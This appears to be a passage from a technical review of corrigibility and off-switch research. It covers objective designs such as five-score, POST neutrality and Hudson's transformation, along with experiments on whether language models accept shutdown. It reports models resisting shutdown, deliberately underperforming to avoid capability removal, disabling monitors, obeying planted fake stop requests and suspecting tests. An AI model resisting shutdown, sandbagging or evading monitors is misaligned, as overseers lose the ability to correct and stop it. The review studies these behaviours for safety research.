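One general result extends easily to several rounds. If the human sees everything the agent sees in every round and makes no mistakes, and there is no penalty for asking her, the agent can always wait for her decision without lowering the payoff. This works because she can allow each action exactly when the best pair of policies would have let it happen.

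Beyond that case, three existing results leave open whether an agent with private information will defer more or less as the rounds go by. Garber and colleagues showed how extra information and messages can change deference in one round, but their theorems don't cover what the players learn from each other's earlier moves. The guarantees in the Oversight Game are for players who see the same state. Hudson proves that a designer can modify nearly any goal so that, over many steps, the agent has no incentive to block updates, but this proof also assumes a fully visible state.

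Solving individual cases is also at least as hard as in the one-round game, because that game is a special case of the longer one and its decision problem is NP-complete. An assessor can still list the policies for a small game, but each policy must now specify a move for every possible history. With ten possible observations per round, an agent must plan for ten situations in round one and at least 100 in round two.

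## Designing objectives that make deferring the best choice

In the games so far, the agent defers only when it estimates that deferring gives the human a higher payoff. Private information, a penalty for asking or a single earlier answer can lead it to bypass her instead. A designer can change what the agent maximises so that it defers even when bypassing her would give her a higher expected payoff.

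### Five scores instead of one

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains the most direct proposal of this kind. Nayebi has the agent maximise a weighted sum of five scores.

| Score | What it measures | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for bypassing the human or switching itself off | −1 or +1 | α1 = 10 |
| Switch | Minus the change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | α2 = 7 |
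| Truth | +1 if every message is true, −1 if any is false | −1 or +1 | α3 = 6 |
| Impact | Minus the average change in a list of other things | −1 to 0 | α4 = 5 |
| Task | The human's payoff | −B to B | α5 = 1 |

The switch and impact scores compare what the agent expects after its move with what it would have expected if it had done nothing. The designer chooses what the impact score covers, which might include whether someone could switch the agent off in the next step and whether the agent's own scores and weights stay the same.

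The weights must meet three conditions:

- α1 > α3 + α4/2 + Bα5, so that waiting is always better than not waiting.
- α3 > α4/2 + Bα5, so that telling the truth is always better than lying.
- α4 > 2Bα5/|c_min|, so that avoiding side effects is always better than gaining task payoff.

c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty the impact score can give. If c_min is −1/2, even a tiny side effect lowers the score by at least 1/2. A designer can arrange this by rounding the size of every side effect up to the next multiple of 1/2.

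With B = 1 and c_min = −1/2, the example weights satisfy the conditions, which become 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4. These conditions are enough because they make the worst total from each good choice higher than the best total from the bad one.

| Choice | Worst total from the good choice | Best total from the bad choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or not | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Tell the truth or lie (while waiting) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
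| Avoid or cause side effects (while waiting and truthful) | 15 | 14.5 | 0.5 |

For example, an agent that waits, lies, causes the largest possible side effects and gets the worst payoff scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. An agent that doesn't wait can score at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The switch weight α2 does not appear in any of the conditions because waiting leaves the switch working.

Nayebi motivates the design with a proof that no single reward gives corrigible behaviour in every environment where the agent can replace its rewards with a larger constant and scores well in states that people consider catastrophic. The weighted total is also a single reward, but it avoids this result because it penalises acting without permission and because the game contains no action that replaces the agent's rewards.

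### Why the theorem doesn't depend on what anyone sees

None of these comparisons depends on the observation structure, the value of the action or the human's policy, so the one-round theorem holds whatever each side sees and however the human decides. Giving the human more information can't make this agent wait less, although it could when the agent maximised only the common payoff.

The theorem's objective makes deferring the best choice by rewarding waiting directly. In the original off-switch game, the agent waits because the human may know something it doesn't. With this objective, the agent scores 20 points more for waiting than for bypassing the human, even if it is certain what the action is worth and the human decides by flipping a coin, so it would also defer to the toddler in the self-driving car.

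In the File Deletion Game, the maximum payoff is 5, so B is 5 and the task weight must fall to 0.2 for the other weights to work. When the code is legacy, bypassing the user raises the average payoff by 3/2, which adds 0.3 points to the agent's score but loses 20 points for deference. The agent therefore always waits. Without messages, the agent and user earn 1 instead of the optimal 7/4. If the agent truthfully reports the code type, they earn 2.

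The truth score doesn't make the agent report anything, since silence contains no false statement. The agent reports the code type because doing so raises the task score, but the impact score can outweigh that gain. Suppose the designer's list includes the files on the user's disk, and the user reads nothing into silence. If the agent stays silent about legacy code, the user allows the code to run only on version 2.0, where it deletes nothing. If the agent reports it, she runs the code on version 1.0 and the files disappear. That lowers the impact part of the total by at least 2.5 half the time, while the better payoff adds only 0.4 on average. The agent therefore stays silent, and they earn 1 again. To prevent this, the designer must leave whatever the task is meant to change off the list.

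The deference score also penalises an agent for withdrawing a proposal it knows is bad. After detecting a broken bracket, Tong's warehouse robot would have to propose the grab anyway and rely on a message to warn the operator, which is safe only if she believes the message.

Finite weights also work only if the designer has set B correctly. With a task weight of 1, an unforeseen gain of more than 20 from bypassing the human would outweigh the deference score. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for a stricter ranking in which no amount of task value can outweigh a shutdown instruction. In their model, an agent can be both useful and easy to shut down only if its preference about shutdown changes with the human's instruction and it treats evading a shutdown she has asked for as infinitely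 worse than complying. This ranking removes the need to know B, but an agent that used it would abandon its whole task to raise the probability of compliance by one in a million.

### When corrigibility doesn't benefit the human

An agent that always waits isn't necessarily useful to the person it waits for. Carey and Everitt identified three conditions that together guarantee a benefit. Adapted to this game, they are:

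- *Obedience*: if the human presses the switch, the agent certainly shuts down.
- *Vigilance*: the human presses the switch whenever acting has a lower expected payoff than not acting, given everything she has seen and heard.
- *Caution*: shutting down immediately has an expected payoff of at least 0.

Carey and Everitt call the combination of vigilance, obedience and caution *shutdown instructability*. A vigilant human allows an action only if, given what she has seen, it is at least as good as stopping. If the agent obeys her, she does at least as well on average as she would by shutting it down immediately, and caution means that immediate shutdown is worth at least 0.

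Only obedience is entirely up to the agent, but the agent can contribute to vigilance by keeping the human informed, and to caution by making sure it can stop safely. For instance, a robot carrying a heavy load shouldn't drop it when shut down.

Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible or beneficial without being both. An agent that bypasses the human to do something that always helps her is beneficial but not corrigible. The five-score agent is corrigible but not beneficial when, for example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.3 and −10 otherwise, and the human errs 40% of the time. Always waiting then earns 10 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −1 on average. An agent that maximised only her payoff would switch itself off and earn 0, but the five-score agent waits because its objective scores waiting 20 points higher than switching off.

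With a vigilant human and a safe shutdown, the five-score agent guarantees a payoff of at least 0. This is a low standard, because in the File Deletion Game without messages, an agent that always waits meets it with little more than half the payoff of the optimal pair.

### Errors in the scores

A trained agent would have to learn its scores from data, so Nayebi also bounds the chance that an agent with imperfect scores acts without permission, lies or causes side effects. In one round, this chance is at most

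(1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 are the three margins in the table above. With margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, the first factor is 3.2. A scoring error of 0.01, on a total that can vary by 46 points, then allows failures in up to 13% of cases.

The paper's abstract describes the scoring error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error across all possible histories. An agent can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a rare situation, which may be the one where someone needs to stop it.

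An earlier version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggested ways to measure the scores in language models, such as using the probability of a stopping token for deference and tests of factual accuracy for truth. The version published in February 2026 presents the framework as a guide to what to estimate, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Testing the guarantee over several rounds

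In the multi-round game, the agent adds up its weighted scores, discounted by a factor of γ per round. It might therefore accept a penalty now to score more later. To rule this out, the theorem requires each margin to be larger than

2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5. For the example weights, B_max is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.0085.

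Better weights can't raise the limit on γ very far. The margin Δ3 equals |c_min|α4 − 2Bα5, which is less than α4. B_max is more than 4α4, because α4 is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition therefore implies 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. Applying the same test to Δ1 and Δ2 lowers the limit to 1/11. With γ this low, the agent values a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point now, but planning ahead requires a γ close to 1.

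The February 2026 version keeps this condition. An appendix to the earlier version says that γ can be as high as 1/3 if c_min is −1, but that calculation leaves α1, α2 and α3 out of B_max. For larger values of γ, the appendix suggests clipping the rewards to a smaller range. Clipping also shrinks the margins, and no margin can exceed the full range of the total, so clipping can't raise the limit on γ above 1/2.

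The result needs a restriction on γ and can fail without one. The deference score gives 0 to an agent that makes no move, so an agent loses 10 points for every round it spends switched off. In a long game with γ = 0.9, those losses add up to 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90, while telling one lie lowers the total by only 12. If the human is about to press the switch, and a lie would stop her from pressing it now or later, the agent gets a higher total by lying. With these weights, that is true for any γ above about 0.55.

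A designer could fix this by giving a switched-off agent the same deference score as one that waits. If the agent can always wait truthfully without side effects, misbehaving could then improve only its later task scores. A small task weight makes that gain negligible. With a task weight of 0.01 and the other weights unchanged, deferring remains best even at γ = 0.99.

The theorem's other parts are also weaker than they look. Its bound on the failure probability multiplies any error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 1/11, the multiplier for ten rounds is about 2.6 billion, so even tiny errors make the bound useless. Its upper bound on the probability of a high reading on the control meter, which measures lost oversight, is never below 61%, and for ten rounds it is at least 95%.

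The last part of the theorem guarantees that the human does at least as well as she would by shutting the agent down immediately, which is called net benefit, provided the total error stays within a limit. That limit is a fraction whose numerator is proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected task payoff in any round without a failure. Nayebi notes that g must therefore be at least B. But no payoff can exceed B, so g must equal B, which makes the limit zero. The guarantee therefore applies only to an agent that makes no errors and earns the maximum payoff in every round.

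This happens because the proof allows shutdown to be worth B in every round. If shutdown is worth 0, as in the original game, the same argument guarantees a net benefit whenever g is positive and failures are rare enough. As published, the multi-round theorem supports deference only for an extremely short-sighted agent with almost perfect scores, but the one-round theorem is unaffected.

The guarantee extends to new agents that the agent creates, but only on the assumption that they inherit the same five scores. Nayebi proves that if an attacker may have changed the scores, no program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave. Auditors can still simulate a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi states that this can efficiently identify agents with no chance of misbehaving within those steps. But sampling can't show that a probability is zero. After 300 runs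 without misbehavior, a failure rate of 1% is still plausible. The test in the earlier version's appendix passes any agent whose estimated failure rate is below 25%.

### Making the agent neutral about when it stops

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that has no preference about how long it runs. The agent satisfies a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A *trajectory* is roughly one possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step trajectory.

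This differs from giving the two lives equal scores, because with equal scores, a slight improvement to either life would create a preference for it. In Thornley's ice cream analogy, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single number can't represent these preferences. The agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much either one is improved.

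Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the odds of different trajectory lengths. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can block its off switch by giving up one paperclip.

| | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20 |
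| Block the switch | 9 | 29 | 95% | 28 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch. The neutral agent leaves it alone, because blocking would lose it a paperclip whether it runs for a short time or a long time. This holds even though nobody wanted the agent to value paperclips.

Thornley regards this as a third line of defence, for cases where training fails to give an agent either the right values or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Neutrality may be easier to train than either of those because it doesn't depend on complicated facts about what people want. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length. Since the agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing the length at random.

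One worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences is open to exploitation. A series of trades could leave it paying for something it could have had for free, so it might fill the gaps itself to prevent this. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

Lost performance is a more serious problem. Thorstad describes a gridworld in which pressing a button lengthens the game from two steps to five, giving the agent time to collect more coins. The neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one 100, it collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Yet the neutral agent gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' usefulness measure, because that measure compares it only with other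 agents whose games last equally long. Thorstad likens its reasoning to that of a tax-dodger who argues that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail.

In practice the agent would seldom choose lengths at random, because almost any real action leaves some chance of shutdown at every moment, and Thornley says the agent then has a definite preference between its options. But it still won't accept a loss to keep itself running. If it has to interrupt its work to recharge, for example, people may have to make sure it does. This is reasonable where people can easily keep the agent running, but it is a serious drawback for a remote probe that has to look after itself.

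Hudson objects that the agent also treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Suppose it has one minute left and can either save the user's work, worth 5 if the shutdown succeeds, or start a new job, worth 8 if the shutdown fails. If it gives both lengths equal weight, it starts the new job, even if the chance of failure is one in a million. The agent prepares badly for the shutdown, though it doesn't resist it. Thornley aims only to keep agents from resisting shutdown, which is less than full corrigibility.

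### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation modifies an existing goal to remove the agent's incentive to block changes to it, including shutdown. The designer first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it gains nothing by blocking updates in other ways. The designer then rewards each action according to what it would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates. Accepting and refusing would then earn the same reward, so the designer adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and cares about nothing that happens later.

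In the earlier grid, where a button disables shutdown requests, the values might be as follows, with a bonus of 1.

| Route | Response to requests | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 6 | 11 |
| Via the button | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Via the button | Accept | 9 | 10 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts any request. It has no reason to provoke one, because as long as it is willing to accept, it gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives. It also avoids the indifferent agent's "managing the news" problem. It values an arm that presses its own button as though it would refuse the resulting shutdown, so it gains nothing from the arm.

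Hudson proves that the agent performs as well as before until the first update request, provided the original goal doesn't include its own survival. An extension penalises creating new agents that resist updates, but it needs a list of the actions that create them.

The main weakness is that the agent may block updates for some other reason. If it could also collect something worth 2 on the detour via the button, it would take the detour and disable the requests as a side effect. Carey's shutdown-button games failed similarly when avoiding the button brought a small reward. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage ways of blocking updates that involve no loss, and advises designers to ensure that tampering with the update channel involves at least a small loss. That works only if they know how much the agent could gain from the tampering. For unintended side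 effects, Hudson suggests adding incentives for cautious actions, similar to the impact score.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% under the transformed one. They still cheated in 92% of cases, which illustrates how an agent can accept correction yet behave badly. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, which is easier than learning one through training.

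### Making shutdown the goal

A designer could go further and make the agent want to be switched off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, asks when it would be a good idea to make this an AI's primary goal, citing earlier work by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson. In Martin and colleagues' version, as described in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of 0. An optimal agent that understands its environment therefore shuts down as soon as it can.

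An agent that prefers to be shut down has the advantage of becoming easier to stop as it gains power, because it would turn itself off if it gained control of its own switch. The drawback is that it would rather shut down than work.

One reply is to keep the switch out of the agent's reach and have people press it when the work is done. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the task takes five steps. The agent then gets −5 for finishing the task, but −2 if it can frighten someone into pressing the switch after two steps. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about agents that score more for shutting down than for working. Letting the agent ask for shutdown would remove the need for threats, but if people always agreed, it would ask immediately. The proposal therefore works best where people can reliably withhold shutdown until the task is finished and the agent has no harmful way to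 make them press the switch sooner.

### Which demands are worth making

These proposals protect against different things, so choosing between them means deciding which behaviour to require.

| Objective | Does the agent ask before acting? | Would it block a shutdown request? | Would it provoke one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores, one round | Always | No | No |
| Neutral about length | Only if its other preferences favour it | Not at a loss | Not at a loss |
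| Transformed goal | Only if the original goal favours it | Possibly, if blocking is free or useful | No |
| Shutdown as the goal | Only if asking brings shutdown closer | No | Yes |

Thorstad argues for fewer demands than Thornley's original three. An agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent requests, but only in specified circumstances. Thorstad does not forbid an agent from causing a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. On this view, the last column of the table matters less than the one before it, although an agent that does harm to provoke a shutdown is still unacceptable.

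For arguments about existential risk, what matters is whether an agent defers to shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Requiring it to defer in other circumstances too can impose what Thorstad calls a safety tax, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when resisting would lead to catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments haven't established how likely that is.

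The five-score design could follow this advice by applying the deference score only where an action might do serious damage. In the File Deletion Game, that could mean running code that might crash the system. The agent would then wait when it has modern code and run legacy code immediately, which earns the optimal 7/4 without any messages.

Someone has to recognise the dangerous cases in advance, which is difficult. If the agent classifies its own actions, it may misclassify the ones that most need checking, such as running legacy code that would delete the user's only copy of her work. A simpler rule, such as waiting before running anything that could delete files, is harder to get wrong. But in this game that rule applies to both kinds of code, so the agent would always wait and, without messages, the payoff would fall back to 1.

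## Testing whether trained systems defer

Nobody writes down a trained language model's objective as a formula, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it defers. An experiment bears on the off-switch game only if it settles five things:

- What did the model know about the value of continuing?
- What did it believe the human knew? A model may doubt an order if it thinks she hasn't noticed that the work is nearly done.
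- Could it wait for her decision, or only obey or disobey?
- What would shutdown cost her, and would it end other useful work?
- Was it clear which instruction took priority?

Most shutdown tests also start later than the game does, because the model receives the order to stop before it chooses. This makes them closer to the obedience model of Milli and colleagues. If the possible gain and loss from continuing are equal, an agent that maximises the human's payoff obeys an order to stop when the human's error rate is below the probability that continuing is harmful.

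### The unfinished maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, of the safety organisation Palisade Research, published *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Thorstad treats it as the most comprehensive study of its kind and describes its design. Thirteen models solved a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a warning that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

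Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt also included an instruction to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

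The position of the instruction mattered too. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers normally intend the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, to outrank the user's messages. So clear wording is not enough if the model doesn't rank its instructions as the developer expects.

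The test leaves most of the five questions open. The models were told to finish the problems and warned of shutdown, but they had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. A model trying to serve the user had to guess whether she cared more about finishing the problems or about the shutdown.

### Self-preservation, task completion or confusion

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's models. If the model complied, it could not submit the answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

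| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request will trigger shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

A model that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted in every row. The coffee robot, which values only its task, should have resisted until the task was finished, whatever its instructions said about priority. A model trying to do what the user wants should have hesitated only when her instructions conflicted, as Gemini did. The clarified instructions also stopped all resistance by o3 and the smaller OpenAI model o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

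The 7% figure exaggerates the resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. They failed models that tried to save their answers before complying, and models that stopped working without issuing the command, apparently believing that this was how to shut down. The clarified prompt both corrected that belief and set the priority, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

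Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried those prompts and found them less effective than its own. Its researchers concluded that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, though they didn't rule out such a preference.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the models may still infer that avoiding shutdown helps them finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished a general tendency to survive from the narrow inference that shutdown would prevent the model from finishing this particular task. The reader answered that the narrow inference was the original worry.

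In theory, the incentive to resist shutdown comes from the goal and requires no survival instinct. But a robot fixed on fetching coffee would also ignore an instruction to put shutdown first, and these models mostly followed that instruction. The results are therefore evidence against both a strong drive to survive and a fixed attachment to the task. They don't show what a model would do if nobody told it that shutdown takes priority.

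Thorstad adds that the maths test was a single task involving no significant harm, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clarification. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the study, but weaker reasons to dismiss it, since users often give agents conflicting instructions.

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), recommend checking whether a behaviour disappears once the user's intent is clear. They applied this to a test in which a model learns that developers will remove some of its abilities if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in about 60% of runs. After they clarified what the user wanted, the rate fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another. Their changes also made the consequences of a high score less prominent, for example by describing them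 at the end of a longer file, so some of the drop may have come from the model attending to them less.

### Turning ordinary work into a shutdown test

ShutdownMod, which Biyani and colleagues released in October 2026, tests models during ordinary programming work. It takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it at a random point and inserts a request to stop. The model under test receives everything up to that point and responds as if the work were its own. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the authorised operator. The software records any attempt to continue working but doesn't execute it.

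The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with a coding agent. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each. They tested seven models with six differently worded requests at ten points per task, for a total of 63,000 planned tests. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model postponed, refused or kept working.

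| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These rates are far below those in the maths test, but the requests were also much clearer. The models had an explicit order, a way to obey it and a way to confirm who had sent it.

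Some of the remaining failures look like confusion. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Other failures were deliberate, at least according to the models' own explanations. In about a quarter of the classified SWE-chat failures, the model put the task first, and 61% of all SWE-chat failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

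Comparing differently worded requests gives a weak test of the theory. In one request, the researchers told the model that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, so continuing had little value. This request had the lowest failure rate in all three sets, between 0.3% and 1.1%, as it should if the agent cares about the value of its work. But the requests differed in other ways too, and when the researchers removed the signature check, an emergency order from a human overseer produced fewer failures than the cancelled task.

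### Knowing who sent the order

Without the signature check, the models had to judge from the text alone whether a request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues report that removing the check raised non-compliance for every model in at least one set of tasks, but they scored the two versions differently. They counted any response that didn't register a stop as non-compliance when there was no check, but when there was one, they counted a response that neither stopped nor continued the work as no decision. The next table applies the stricter rule to both versions on Terminal-Bench.

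| Model | No stop, with the check | No stop, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six models still stopped more reliably with the check. DeepSeek failed to stop about four times as often with the check, perhaps because the interface was more complicated and the model made formatting errors. Even if formatting errors were the cause, these failures are a problem for an operator who needs the agent to stop.

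The researchers also planted fake stop requests, which the models should have ignored, in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests and Grok for 15, while Fable stopped for one and Qwen for none. A sentence in a data file carries no information about the user's interests, so an agent that obeys it isn't making the calculation the theory describes. A model that stops at anyone's request would score well on a test that only counts refusals to stop.

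### Experiments on the variables in the theory

No published shutdown test appears to separately vary how unsure the model is about the user's wishes, how reliable the user is, and what only the model knows. The tool-use experiment with the Oversight Game trained two models to coordinate their checks but gave neither private information.

The closest experiment, in Chu and Huang's *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), tests trust between collaborators. In each of 324 scenarios, a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or take over. The scenarios include the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

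Many of the mistakes were unnecessary checks. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models still checked. Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best first step was not to check. An agent with the same habit in the off-switch game would ask the human even when the cost of asking exceeded Δ. Skipping a worthwhile check was less common. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios.

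Wrong beliefs explain only part of this. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Unlike the human in the off-switch game, the partner in this experiment has no authority to stop the model.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) includes prompts that vary the length of a shutdown. The model picks a number from 1 to 3 and scores that many points, but picking 3 also triggers a shutdown whose length is rated from 0 to 10. The prompt mentions no later work that the shutdown would interrupt, so a model that maximized only points should always pick 3. To vary the loss from shutdown as the theory defines it, an experimenter would have to give the model useful work that the shutdown would interrupt.

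*The Veto Variable* tested whether models can work out the incentive by giving eight of them an abstract description of an agent that has a settled goal and can be overridden by humans. In 60 of 79 answers, the model concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. But the agent was described as seeing no corrective value in being overridden, which removes the reason for deferring in the off-switch game. The result shows that models can follow the argument, but it doesn't show that they want to avoid oversight.

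### An experiment based on the File Deletion Game

The File Deletion Game would make a good test because its predictions change sharply when the information changes. A program could play the user. The experimenter could tell the model exactly what the user sees and how she decides, give it the payoffs, and instruct it to maximise them. The model could then run the code, ask the user, or withdraw the proposal.

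In the basic version, the players have the same information as in the original game, so the user blocks the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. If she also knows the code type, she allows the code only when it matches her system. The table shows the best move in each condition, with Δ, minus any penalty for asking, in brackets.

| Condition | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
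| Basic version | Run (−1.5) | Ask (+2.5) |
| Model can't see the code type | Ask (+0.5) | Ask (+0.5) |
| User also sees the code type | Ask (+0.5) | Ask (+2.5) |
| User sees the code type but errs 40% of the time | Run (−0.3) | Ask (+0.5) |
| User sees the code type, but asking costs 1 | Run (−0.5) | Ask (+1.5) |
| As above, and the model is 90% sure she has version 2.0 | Withdraw (−0.7) | Run (−0.5) |

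For example, suppose the code is legacy and the user knows it. If she never makes mistakes, asking earns 3 on version 1.0 and 0 on version 2.0, an average of 1.5. Running the code without asking earns an average of 1, so the model should ask. If she makes mistakes 40% of the time, asking earns an average of only 0.7, so the model should run the code without asking.

A model that always asked would match 7 of the 12 entries, so its overall score would not be very informative. The cases in which the best move changes are more useful. With legacy code, the model should switch from running to asking when the user can see the code type, and back to running when she becomes unreliable, which a model with a fixed habit could not do. With 200 runs per entry, the margin of error on each rate would be at most about 7 percentage points.

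Before each run, the experimenter should ask the model what the user knows and what each outcome is worth, because a wrong answer in the run could otherwise come from misreading the rules. The experimenter should also change the story and the numbers, and recalculate the predictions, in case the model remembers the published game.

A further version could distinguish a model that maximises the user's payoff from one that obeys her. Suppose the experimenter asks the unreliable user about legacy code on the model's behalf, she refuses, and the model can still run it. There is a 40% chance that she has version 1.0, so running the code is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average. An agent that only maximised her payoff would override her. Many people would prefer an agent that stopped, so a model that departed from the theory here might be safer.

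### What the results could show

Instead of maximising expected payoff, a language model might imitate how a careful assistant usually behaves, or follow whichever instruction stands out most. If it failed the File Deletion test, the mathematics of the game would still be correct, but we would have less reason to use Δ to predict its behaviour. If it passed, Δ would be a useful guide to similar cases, though the model might still behave differently if the payoffs weren't listed.

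Behaviour alone also can't establish a motive. *Model Incrimination* points out that confusion can lead to the same action as bad intent. The UK AI Security Institute notes that researchers find worrying behaviour by looking for it, so how often it occurs in ordinary use remains unclear.

Low resistance rates also need careful interpretation. Four models never resisted in almost 3,000 SWE-chat tests each, but all of those tests came from the same 50 sessions. If a model resisted at least once in 5% of sessions, a sample of 50 would include none of those sessions about 8% of the time. ShutdownMod also can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send a stop request, because such an agent would appear fully compliant.

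Models may behave differently if they suspect a test. In 33% of the runs in the maths experiment where Gemini didn't comply at once, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. When Gemini was told in advance to allow shutdown, it failed to comply much less often, but its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 89% of those failures. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from the model trying to solve what it took to be the real problem. Suspicion could also make a model comply in a test and resist elsewhere.

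Realistic settings reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Those estimates don't measure what the tested models suspected. A File Deletion test with an explicit payoff table would probably look artificial. A second version could place the same choice inside a recorded coding session, where the agent has read code that the user hasn't opened. The experimenter would then know less about how the model valued each outcome, and could test only whether its choices moved in the predicted direction.
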